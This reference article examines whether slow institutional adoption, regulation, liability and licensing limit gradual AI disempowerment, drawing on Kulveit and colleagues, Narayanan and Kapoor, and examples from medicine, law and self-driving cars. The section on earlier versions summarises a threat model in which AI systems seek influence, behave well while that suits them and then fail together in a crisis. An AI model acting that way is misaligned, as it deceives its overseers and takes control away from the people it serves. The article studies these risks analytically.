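# Adoption and institutional change as limits on gradual AI disempowerment

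## Gradual disempowerment and the spread of technology

Gradual disempowerment is a lasting loss of human influence over the economy, states and culture that would build up as AI replaced people in many separate roles, without a coordinated takeover. It is the main example of slow failure, meaning any AI catastrophe that unfolds over years through the ordinary use of AI. Most older accounts of AI catastrophe describe a sudden event in which a very capable system escapes control and outmanoeuvres everyone. In gradual disempowerment, companies, ministries and households each hand over a little more work because AI does it better or more cheaply, and nobody ever decides that people should lose influence.

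How close the world is to gradual disempowerment depends on both what AI can do and how much people and organizations use it. AI safety researchers have asked what would happen if AI replaced people throughout society. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, drawing on an older theory of how innovations spread, argue that a change on that scale would take decades.

### Why institutions serve people

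Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from a question that sounds naive: why do economies and governments serve people as well as they do? Part of the answer is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The larger part, they think, is that these systems cannot run without human work. They call the result implicit alignment. ("Alignment" here means the degree to which a system gives people what they want. AI researchers normally use the word of AI systems, and Kulveit and colleagues do not mean by it that present societies are just.)

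Their example is a cup of coffee. A customer in a rich city can reliably buy one because farmers, logistics workers and baristas want wages, and the customer has money mainly because other people will pay for the customer's work. Nobody in the chain has to care about the customer. By their figures, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of US GDP, and pay for labor has taken around 60 percent for over a century, so most economic activity serves human wants and relies on human work.

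States depend on people too, for taxes, soldiers and officials. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security services, and they can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live largely off oil or similar revenue, as a partial preview of what happens when this dependence weakens. A government that has little need to tax its citizens can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and the citizens lose much of their influence over it. Culture has had a cruder safeguard. Ideas need people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them.

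From there the argument runs through six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems are at present fairly well aligned with what people want, though nothing guarantees that they stay so.
2. Deliberate acts such as voting and buying keep them aligned, and so does their reliance on human labor and thought.
3. If they come to rely less on people, both of these mechanisms weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
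4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems influence one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If misalignment grows across all of them, people would probably end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, which would be an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

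None of this requires an AI system that deceives anyone or seeks power. It could happen even if each system did exactly what its operator asked. Taxing AI profits and paying the proceeds to citizens may not solve the problem. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state would no longer depend on its citizens' taxes, while citizens would depend on the state for income, so economic leverage would shift from citizens to the state.

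The third claim depends heavily on its "if" clause, which is about what organizations rely on. Software that could run a tax office doesn't reduce the office's need for clerks until somebody installs it and lets the clerks go. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect that, chiefly competition between firms and between states, but they reason from incentives and offer no timetable.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

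Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, even better than now, while their share of influence shrinks. Labor's share of GDP falls toward zero, and people live on investments, state transfers or a basic income. Growth looks excellent, but more and more of it goes to AI operations that serve no human purpose. Elections still take place, but the winners ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones. Kulveit and colleagues compare the effect on culture to the situation of the Indigenous peoples of North America. Modern tools have in some ways made these peoples' art and ties across tribes richer than ever, but their cultures remain marginal within the states around them.

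Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich by official measures. AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. Producers stop making goods that use many resources for human customers, who now have little of the money. People cannot understand the law without machine help, and the state begins to see its population as a security risk.

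Relative disempowerment, the milder degree, would be hard for people living through it to recognize because it resembles prosperity. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by simulations that the economists Korinek and Suh published in 2024, in which wages rise for a time as automation advances and then collapse before it is complete. The model is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows why rising pay would be poor evidence of safety. Kulveit and colleagues consider relative disempowerment a catastrophe even if quality of life never drops below today's, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its own choosing. That judgment is open to dispute, since someone who cares mainly about living standards could accept their whole forecast of disempowerment and be much less alarmed.

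Kulveit and colleagues also presented the argument as a position paper at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. By October 2026, CBS News had covered it for a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, in which one researcher calls gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem."

### Earlier and parallel versions

The idea of gradual disempowerment predates the term. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described a slow catastrophe caused by pursuing what can be measured. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that can be scored quickly, such as lowering reported crime, and much worse at pursuing what the scores stand for, such as preventing crime. As AI takes over more of the work, the scores and the real aims diverge across companies, police forces and legislatures, until human reasoning has little influence over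 where society is heading. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper." A companion scenario, "going out with a bang," adds AI systems that have come to seek influence for its own sake. They behave well while doing so benefits them, and then many fail together during a crisis from which people cannot recover.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a philosophical distinction between two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, the risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by one superintelligent system with global reach. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many ordinary AI systems each do limited damage in particular sectors, and the damage compounds until society is so fragile that a triggering event causes an irrecoverable collapse. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before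 2025, and disinformation and surveillance have eroded trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then takes down power grids on three continents, and markets, public order and finally peace between states break down. The scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues differs in that it requires neither a crash nor an attacker.

All of these accounts assume wide use of AI. Christiano says his post "envisions reasonably broad deployment," which becomes less likely the faster AI improves, and that with a fast enough takeoff similar problems would play out inside a single AI lab. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario follows from "rapid and unmanaged deployment" starting in the late 2020s. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, competitive pressure drives adoption.

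In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues treat society as passively driven by technology. Jedlička objects that their feedback loops only reinforce the harm and that hardly anyone in their scenarios resists effectively, though the history of technology includes many people who organized, refused or changed course. This slightly overstates the case against Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that any rule that sacrifices profit invites evasion, and that a country that holds back risks falling behind the rest. Their account therefore includes resistance, but it does not measure how strong that resistance is or how long it would last. Answering those questions requires research on how technologies spread.

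### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. "Normal" is compatible with enormous effects, since their comparisons are electricity and the internet. What they reject is the idea that the technology sets its own pace. They divide the path from the laboratory to society into stages:

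- Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, that extend what AI can do.
- Innovation is the development of products and applications that businesses and consumers can use.
- Adoption is the decision of a person, a team or a firm to use a technology.
- Diffusion is the broader social process through which the level of adoption rises. If a technology is disruptive enough, diffusion may require changes to the structure of organizations, to social norms and to law.

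A reviewer for the online journal Jotwell illustrates the scheme with legal research, and the example can be extended to all of the stages. Invention happens when a lab trains a language model that reads and summarizes court decisions better than its predecessor. Innovation happens when a software company builds the model into a tool that finds precedents and drafts a memo on them. Adoption is a single decision, in which a partner at a small law firm buys a subscription and asks an associate to try the tool on a tenancy dispute. Diffusion is what follows when thousands of firms do the same: clients balk at paying by the hour for memos that take minutes, firms rethink how many juniors to hire and how to train them, and courts write rules for machine-drafted filings.

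People often take evidence about one stage for evidence about another. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides for a talk based on the essay, Narayanan matches each stage to a different measure. Benchmarks measure methods, uplift studies test whether professionals do better work with a product than without it, surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators track later adaptation. For example, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of people taking the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that this reveals very little about its ability to practise law, because the exam emphasizes recall of the subject, and much of a lawyer's most valuable work can't be checked against an answer key.

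The limits on speed also differ by stage. In research, people concentrate on a few popular ideas. In product development, a system that usually works may still be too unreliable to sell. During adoption, users have to learn what a tool is good for, and organizations and legislatures move more slowly than users do.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that "deployment is not diffusion." A company can now put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people almost overnight, but that access doesn't show how many of them use it, for how long or for what. They describe capability thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient for real-world impact, and they expect that impact to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing quickly. Only data on use can test this part of their view, so an impressive or disappointing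 new model is not evidence either way.

A footnote to the guide concedes that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI developers achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research needed to build better AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also leaves out military AI entirely. This is a large omission here because governments' dependence on human soldiers and police is one of the main supports for Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

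The two camps disagree less about slow harms than their reputations suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI used as a normal technology to bring risks such as concentration of power, job losses in particular occupations, democratic backsliding and mass surveillance. They compare their emphasis on such risks to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, but they think these harms, though extremely serious, are unlikely to be existential.

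Together, the two literatures describe a single process. Researchers improve the methods, companies turn them into products, and organizations adopt the products and slowly reorganize around them. At some point people begin to delegate, which means accepting an AI system's output without a person who can and does check it. The law firm in the example has adopted its research tool, but as long as its lawyers read every precedent the tool finds, the firm still depends on their judgment. The loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear starts later, once the checking stops and the firm could manage without the people who did it. Narayanan and Kapoor find the length of this process reassuring because it gives people many opportunities to intervene. Kulveit and colleagues think the incentives at those points mostly push people to delegate more.

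Forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, identifies this as one of three key questions that divide them. The others are whether current approaches can reach human-level AI at all and how abruptly capability would rise.

In late 2026, AI does many tasks that until recently took an expert, but people still run most companies, courts, schools and ministries. Frontier capability, which is what the best existing systems can do, exceeds deployed capability, which is what the systems at work inside organizations actually do. AI's role in running institutions may be limited by capability, if even the best systems still lack something the work requires, or by uptake, if they could already do much more of it but institutions have yet to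 let them.

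## What it means for adoption to be the binding constraint

Few people on either side of the debate about gradual disempowerment deny that organizations adopt new technology slowly. Calling adoption the binding constraint is a stronger claim. It means that wider or deeper use of existing AI would greatly change how much influence people keep, while better AI would change it little. The phrase comes from economics, where it has a fairly exact meaning.

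*Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) is written for governments that lack the political capital to carry out every reform recommended to them. It advises them to start with the obstacle whose removal would do the most for growth. It measures an obstacle by its multiplier, or shadow price, which is the gain from easing that obstacle slightly, leaving aside any side effects. An obstacle binds when its multiplier is large, and even one that looks very bad may have a multiplier near zero. A country that taxes foreign borrowing very heavily, for instance, may gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax if its firms see little worth investing in.

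*Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) applies the idea to education. By 2005 Thailand had only reached the level of schooling that Ghana had in 2000, yet Thai incomes had boomed while Ghanaian incomes stagnated. More schooling evidently wasn't what Ghana lacked most. Santos and Hani stress that a factor binds only if it is scarcer than the other things firms need alongside it. By the same logic, evidence that adoption is slow can't establish that adoption binds without a comparison between adoption and capability.

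They also list four signs of a binding constraint, and each has a counterpart for AI:

- *A high price.* If the ability to fit AI into an organization is scarcer than AI capability, someone should be paying for it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* mentions OpenAI's Forward Deployed Engineers, who work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, to get AI into use.
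- *Movement when the constraint eases.* Use should jump when existing AI becomes easier to use. According to the guide, hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, nearly a year after their release. Then GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, and their use rose dramatically.
- *Attempts to get around it.* Employees who use chatbots that their employer hasn't approved would be an example.
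- *Success for those who need the scarce factor least.* Economists call this the test of camels and hippos, since a place with many camels and no hippos is probably short of water. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts widespread adoption of coding assistants at one to four years after release. Medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, clinical integration and training.

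These examples are suggestive at best, because GPT-5 was a new model as well as a more convenient one, and AI may be better at code than at medicine.

### A model of one social function

The following model is this reference's own illustration, not a result from the literature. Take a single social function, such as deciding claims for disability benefits, and let D be the share of the work that AI decides:

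D = q × a × d

- q is the share of the work that AI could do, given the records and tools that a human official has.
- a is the share of that work in which offices actually use AI.
- d is the share of that use in which the AI system's output stands without an effective human check.

Under these definitions, if AI fails only because an office keeps its files on paper, the obstacle lowers a but does not change q. If an official signs every decision but has no time to read the file, the check isn't effective, so those decisions count toward d.

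Suppose, using invented numbers, that q = 0.6, a = 0.3 and d = 0.1. Out of 1,000 claims, AI could handle 600. Offices use it on 180 of those, and in 18 cases nobody effectively checks the result, so D = 0.018. The table raises one factor at a time to its maximum.

| Change | D | Claims per 1,000 that AI decides | Multiple of starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | 18 | 1 |
| Perfect capability (q = 1) | 0.030 | 30 | 1.67 |
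| Full adoption (a = 1) | 0.060 | 60 | 3.3 |
| Full delegation (d = 1) | 0.180 | 180 | 10 |

Raising a factor to 1 multiplies D by 1 divided by that factor's starting value, so the smallest factor has the most room to increase D. In this example, an AI system that could handle every claim would less than double D. Delegation (d) has far more room than adoption in the narrow sense (a). People who call adoption the bottleneck usually combine the two. Their product here is 0.03, so raising both to 1 would multiply D by about 33. Separating them is still useful because they have different limits. For example, a slow procurement office limits a, while a claimant's right to have a person review the decision limits d.

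Capability still counts for something in this model. A 10 percent rise in q, from 0.60 to 0.66, raises D by 10 percent, exactly as a 10 percent rise in d would. Strictly speaking, then, no single factor binds. A stricter version of the thesis needs a different formula:

D = min(q, a, d)

Each letter is now a ceiling on the share of *all* claims. AI can handle 60 percent of them, offices have set it up for 30 percent, and the law lets it decide 10 percent unreviewed. D is 0.1, and neither better AI nor more adoption would change it. If the legislature relaxes the law, D rises until it reaches 0.3, where adoption becomes the binding constraint. If offices then adopt AI more widely, D can rise to 0.6, where capability binds.

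Some functions probably resemble the strict version and others the product version. A statute that permits automatic approval only below a fixed sum acts as a ceiling, because a better model doesn't make more cases eligible. If an agency instead tries AI on a steady fraction of the tasks AI can do, D will rise with every new model. The cleanest test would be to measure D before and after a much better model arrives, while the rules, budgets and procedures stay the same.

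Under either formula, q can't exceed 1, so once AI can do nearly all the work of some function, any further rise in D has to come from uptake. The adoption thesis therefore becomes easier to defend as AI improves, but also less comforting, because uptake is then the only thing still holding D down. D for one function is also a poor guide to society as a whole, since a measure for society would need to give an army's decisions far more weight than a bakery's.

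### When better AI also raises uptake

The model's main weakness is that the table holds a and d fixed while q changes. Suppose better AI raises q from 0.6 to 0.9. Officials notice that it makes fewer mistakes, so they use it on half of the work it can do and stop checking 30 percent of the results. D becomes 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.135, which is 7.5 times the starting value. Capability directly contributes a factor of only 1.5, and the other factor of 5 comes through a and d. An analyst who looked only at the three numbers would conclude that uptake had driven the change, even though better AI led to all of it.

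Hausmann and colleagues faced a similar difficulty. The second term in their formula for the gain from a reform covers its side effects on other distortions. For example, cutting a tariff on an intermediate good can make an overprotected final-goods industry still more profitable, which may leave the country worse off. Because such interactions are very hard to predict, Hausmann and colleagues advise reformers to pursue large direct effects and worry less about side effects. That advice is of little use for AI, because the dispute is about the side effect of capability on uptake.

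The side effect could also be negative. Jedlička lists reactance, the tendency to resist pressure on one's freedom, among the social mechanisms likely to matter as AI spreads. A more capable system might frighten a public that had tolerated a weaker one. But Jedlička's list also includes attachment and lock-in, which would raise a and d or keep them high.

Delegation may also lead to more delegation. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this with two coupled differential equations, one for human capability and one for delegation. In the model, the loss of skill becomes self-reinforcing and irreversible beyond a critical threshold. Officials in the benefits office would by then have stopped reviewing claims and forgotten how, so the check would be ineffective even where the law still required it. The mechanism is plausible, but the threshold comes from the equations, not from observation,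 and the randomized trials that would measure two of the model's key parameters are left to future work.

### The dispute over diffusion speed

In their April 2026 RAND review of forecasts, Sarma and colleagues treat the link between capability and uptake as an open question. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, and ask how quickly it would transform the economy and society once it existed. In the model's terms, they assume q is close to 1, and the dispute is over how fast a and d follow.

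On the rapid-diffusion view, AI of that kind could adapt to each organization, learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems. Competition between firms and between states would add pressure to adopt it quickly. The slow adoption of earlier technologies would then be a poor guide, because electric motors could not help a factory reorganize around them. On the slow-diffusion view, which Narayanan and Kapoor hold, regulatory approval, liability, organizational change and the need for physical infrastructure slow adoption however capable the AI is, and public or labor opposition may slow it further.

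Sarma and colleagues call the evidence mixed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but the productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption. Management consultants at Boston Consulting Group did more and better work with GPT-4 on tasks within its capabilities, and markedly worse work on tasks outside them. In a randomized trial by the AI evaluator METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up by 20 percent. Danish data through early 2024 showed minimal effects on the labor market.

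Little of this evidence separates the two views. Slow diffusion would produce flat productivity, but so might the early years of a fast transformation, while firms are still investing in training and new procedures. The tools in these studies are also long out of date. A later revision of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports an October 2026 interview with the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 had forecast very small productivity gains from AI. He acknowledged that AI agents had arrived faster than expected but maintained that adoption in production remained slow. That fits the adoption thesis, though it is one economist's judgment.

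Some of the disagreement comes from forecasters predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products or workflows, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right. The review calls people who hold both views "economic skeptics," though they can believe in very fast technical progress. A 2023 survey of AI researchers is weak evidence that they expect a similar gap. Its median dates were 2047 for human-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labor, but the review attributes the difference partly to the need for deployment and elsewhere to how the survey worded its questions.

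Sarma and colleagues doubt that adoption and productivity figures will gradually settle the matter. Settling it may require watching AI far more capable than today's run into real barriers, or a better theory of how much capability it takes to overcome them. They find no model with validated parameters that links capability to social change. The indicators they want researchers to collect, such as enterprise deployment rates and frequency of use, would mostly measure a. Only one, the extent to which organizations deploy autonomous agents in critical workflows, comes close to measuring d, and even that would not show whether anyone effectively checks the agents' output. Their review summarizes existing literature and contains no new experiments, and language models drafted most of its text, which the human authors checked and revised.

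### Delay, onset and prevention

People who agree that adoption is the binding constraint can mean three different things. We can tell these meanings apart by asking what would happen if AI companies reached a given level of capability two years earlier than expected.

On the *delay* reading, the loss of influence would also come about two years earlier. Capability sets the schedule, and adoption delays the outcome without changing it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* offers a reason to expect this, which is that even if AI brings only modest gains, firms may have to adopt it once competitors do, provided the gains cover the cost. The delay reading gains support if obstacles keep falling and slow sectors follow fast ones after a fairly regular interval. Evidence against it would be D levelling off in some sectors for many years while AI keeps improving and competitors elsewhere delegate more.

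On the *onset* reading, the two years would make little difference, because the loss begins when institutions let AI decide, which may be long after AI is good enough to do so. This is the binding-constraint claim in its strict sense. If it is right, the same AI systems should start to displace human judgment at very different dates in different places, depending on local rules and organization, and a new model should change little by itself. The guide's example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, shows that an institution can leave better technology unused for decades. If D rose soon after each big advance in capability, in sectors with very different rules, that would be evidence against the onset reading.

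In the *prevention* reading, the most optimistic one, D stays below the level at which people lose lasting influence, or people push it back down. Narayanan and Kapoor describe such a future, in which people and organizations keep control and human work increasingly consists of controlling AI. They don't think this happens by itself, and call their position "as much a prescription as a prediction." In the model, even if q and a both reached 1, AI would decide only 2 percent of claims with d at 0.02, about as many as in the starting example. The organized resistance that Jedlička finds missing from gradual scenarios is one way prevention could happen, but Jedlička uses historical cases to illustrate patterns, not to estimate how often resistance succeeds.

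A low D today is not evidence for prevention, because D would also be low in the early years of a delay. Better evidence would come from functions where offices already use AI for most of what it can do. The prevention reading gains support if human reviewers there keep catching and overturning the AI's mistakes year after year, and if institutions that withdraw an AI system after a failure can afford to keep it out. It loses support if reviewers come to approve nearly everything, or if withdrawals last only until the next budget.

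## Safety rules, liability and licensing as limits on adoption

Some of the most deliberate barriers to AI adoption are in medicine, law, transport and other fields where a mistake can ruin or end a life. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, describe "extremely strong safety-related speed limits" in such fields and predict that slow diffusion will remain the norm there.

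Suppose a company has built a model that reads a patient's records and recommends treatment as well as a specialist would. Five things can still keep it from deciding anyone's care:

1. *Validation.* The company tests the model on past patients whose outcomes it knows, and a careful hospital repeats the test on its own patients. Bad results at either stage can end the project before any doctor relies on it.
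2. *Regulatory approval.* If the law treats the software as a medical device, the company generally needs authorization to sell it for that purpose, however good the model is.
3. *Insurance.* A hospital that is free to buy the model may find that its insurer won't cover harm caused by AI. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.
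4. *Professional licensing.* The hospital can install the model, but only a licensed clinician may prescribe drugs or operate. The model can recommend treatment but can't act alone.
5. *Liability.* Courts decide who pays if a patient comes to harm, and a large judgment can drive a product off the market. Fear of such a judgment often acts much earlier, when lawyers for the company and the hospital read the contract.

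In the formula D = q × a × d, the first three limits mostly hold down adoption (a), while licensing holds down delegation (d). Liability holds down both, but it could come to encourage them instead. Today, a doctor who departs from normal practice to follow a bad AI recommendation is in a weak legal position. Once most hospitals use such a model, a doctor who ignores its recommendation may have to justify that decision.

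### Old statistics and a leaking sepsis model

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence concerns predictive optimization, the use of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their future behavior or outcomes. With colleagues, they listed about 50 applications, including predictions of crime, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most use decades-old statistical techniques, chiefly regression on a few hand-picked inputs. Few use random forests, which combine many decision trees, and none use transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that diffusion in these areas lags decades behind innovation. They consider safety a major reason, since developers find it harder to anticipate how a complex, opaque model will behave in every setting.

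Another possible explanation is that complex models add little here. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020), 160 teams used years of detailed survey data to predict outcomes such as children's school grades and families' evictions. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than a regression with four inputs. An agency that keeps its regression may therefore lose little accuracy, in which case its old software is not evidence of safety barriers.

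The list also records the age of the method, whereas gradual disempowerment depends on who decides. Narayanan and Kapoor note that these applications have proliferated. If a judge always follows a risk score, the judge has delegated the decision, regardless of whether the score comes from a regression or a transformer. Institutions in these cases allowed such delegation even though they kept out newer techniques.

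They illustrate the need for caution with a tool from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts.

A data leak had hidden the problem. Developers train such a model on old records that show which patients had sepsis. One of the inputs was whether a physician had prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. On old records, the model could therefore "predict" the illness partly from a doctor's response to it. On a ward, the tool is supposed to warn the doctor before treatment starts, when that clue doesn't exist. Testing on more old records wouldn't have exposed the error, because they contain the same clue.

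*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports an independent test of a sepsis prediction tool on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The tool missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, though it raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. Hundreds of American hospitals had already installed it by then, so the case is poor evidence that hospitals adopt such tools slowly, though it is a good argument that they should.

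### Two decades of self-driving cars

In 2004 the US defense research agency DARPA offered a prize for a driverless run across the Mojave Desert, and no vehicle got further than about 12 kilometers. The next year, five vehicles finished a desert course of about 212 kilometers. Google began its own project in 2009, and in October 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of it, began offering the general public rides with nobody at the wheel in the suburbs of Phoenix.

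Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a loop in which better technology allowed more realistic driving or play, which produced better data, which improved the technology. This took a few hours for AlphaZero but over two decades for the cars, because safety limited how much larger each round of driving could be than the one before.

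For most of those twenty years the cars couldn't drive well enough, so that time doesn't count as slow adoption of a finished technology. Safety limits slowed the technology's improvement, because the cars had to drive on real roads to get better. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but only for skills that AI can't learn in simulation or from existing records.

Expansion since 2020 has been much quicker. Waymo's service reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). On October 14 the company dropped the waiting list in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, three of its newer markets, so anyone there can now hail a car (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Later that month it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage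 in 5 cities*). State data show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Regulators can also withdraw permission. California suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked down, and Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service. Once the long wait for approval is over, though, delegation to the taxis is nearly complete from the first day. Remote staff can help a car that gets stuck, but no person checks each turn.

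### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains the procedure. Most AI devices so far have been moderate-risk. Their makers usually file a 510(k) notification, which must show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market in its intended use, technology and performance. A novel product of low or moderate risk can instead go through de novo classification. High-risk devices need full premarket approval, with clinical evidence.

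Under this system, regulators review a device at one point in time and assume that it will stay largely the same. That assumption fits a hip implant better than it fits software, so Congress authorized predetermined change control plans in 2022. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes what it will change and how it will assess each change. It needs no new submission for changes that follow the plan.

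The FDA has authorized many AI-based medical devices. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,614 on the agency's list, up from 1,451 a year earlier. As of September 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, none of them used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. But new methods sometimes reach clearance within years rather than decades. That same month, the FDA cleared chest X-ray software derived from a foundation model, a term that dates only from 2021 and means a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes the software as reportedly one of the first of its kind.

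Generative AI is harder to review because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test. Many products are also built on another company's model, which neither the device maker nor the FDA can fully inspect. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that raises the idea of a "competency assessment," loosely inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated. A device would undergo benchmark tests, then clinical confirmation. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments. The FDA has not yet issued formal guidance.

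American medicine uses generative AI even though no generative devices have been authorized. The device definition excludes administrative software and some software that advises clinicians. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space," and that many companies will stay outside it until the agency clarifies what it wants. Device rules have thus kept generative AI out of regulated diagnosis and treatment but have not stopped it from spreading in administrative work.

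### High-risk AI in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets its heaviest routine duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that analyse CVs, evaluate school exams or assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). These duties cover matters such as risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight (Pinsent Masons, *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*).

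As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27 and postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products (Council of the EU, *Timeline*).

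The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the amendment on the grounds that delays in technical standards and in national systems for assessing compliance made the burden on companies heavier than expected. The amendment also narrows the definition of a "safety component," which helps determine whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. A system whose maker intends it only for convenience, efficiency or automation no longer counts as a safety component.

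Narayanan and Kapoor cited the EU's AI Act in 2025 as an example of a legal limit on how fast AI is adopted. So far, the Act can have slowed high-risk uses only by leading companies to avoid building systems they may later have to redesign. Older EU data protection rules limit adoption more at present, because they already restrict fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects.

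### Legal advice

American states generally allow only licensed lawyers to practice law. GPT-4 reportedly passed the bar exam, but passing does not give software a license. In early 2023 the company DoNotPay planned to have an AI system coach a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. Its chief executive dropped the plan after, by his account, state bar officials warned of prosecution. The Federal Trade Commission later made the company pay $193,000 and barred it from advertising its service as equal to a human lawyer unless it has evidence.

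Legal licensing rules govern who may sell legal services and appear for a client. They don't stop a tenant from asking a chatbot about an eviction notice, and they let lawyers draft with AI as long as they take responsibility for the result. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Licensing therefore does little to limit lawyers' use of AI and mainly limits what they can delegate to it, by keeping a person answerable for each filing.

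In medicine, the distinction between product and professional is becoming less clear. Some people cited by the Congressional Research Service would regulate generative AI more like a health care provider than a device. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. If lawmakers created a license for AI, licensing would become a way for AI to enter medical practice.

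### Can governments simply loosen the rules?

Legal barriers to AI adoption last only as long as the laws that set them. The EU proposed to delay its high-risk rules in November 2025, and the delay was in force eight months later. In the United States, the Trump administration has called for faster AI adoption, and the FDA has relaxed its guidance on wellness products and on software that advises clinicians. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* goes further, allowing the agency to choose not to enforce premarket authorization while a manufacturer collects data on real patients. The FDA (2026) announced the first participant, the glucose-monitor maker Dexcom, in July. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* lists four companies, two of which use generative AI. One of the two, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls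 with an AI voice agent.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that these exceptions are small. The FDA expects to admit about ten American manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, or around 40 at most. Their devices must accompany treatment supervised by a clinician and must not pose a potential for serious risk, and the FDA expects the companies to apply for authorization eventually. The EU has postponed the main duties it imposes but has not repealed them. The amendment takes machinery out of the full high-risk regime, but according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, equivalent requirements are to move into machinery law.

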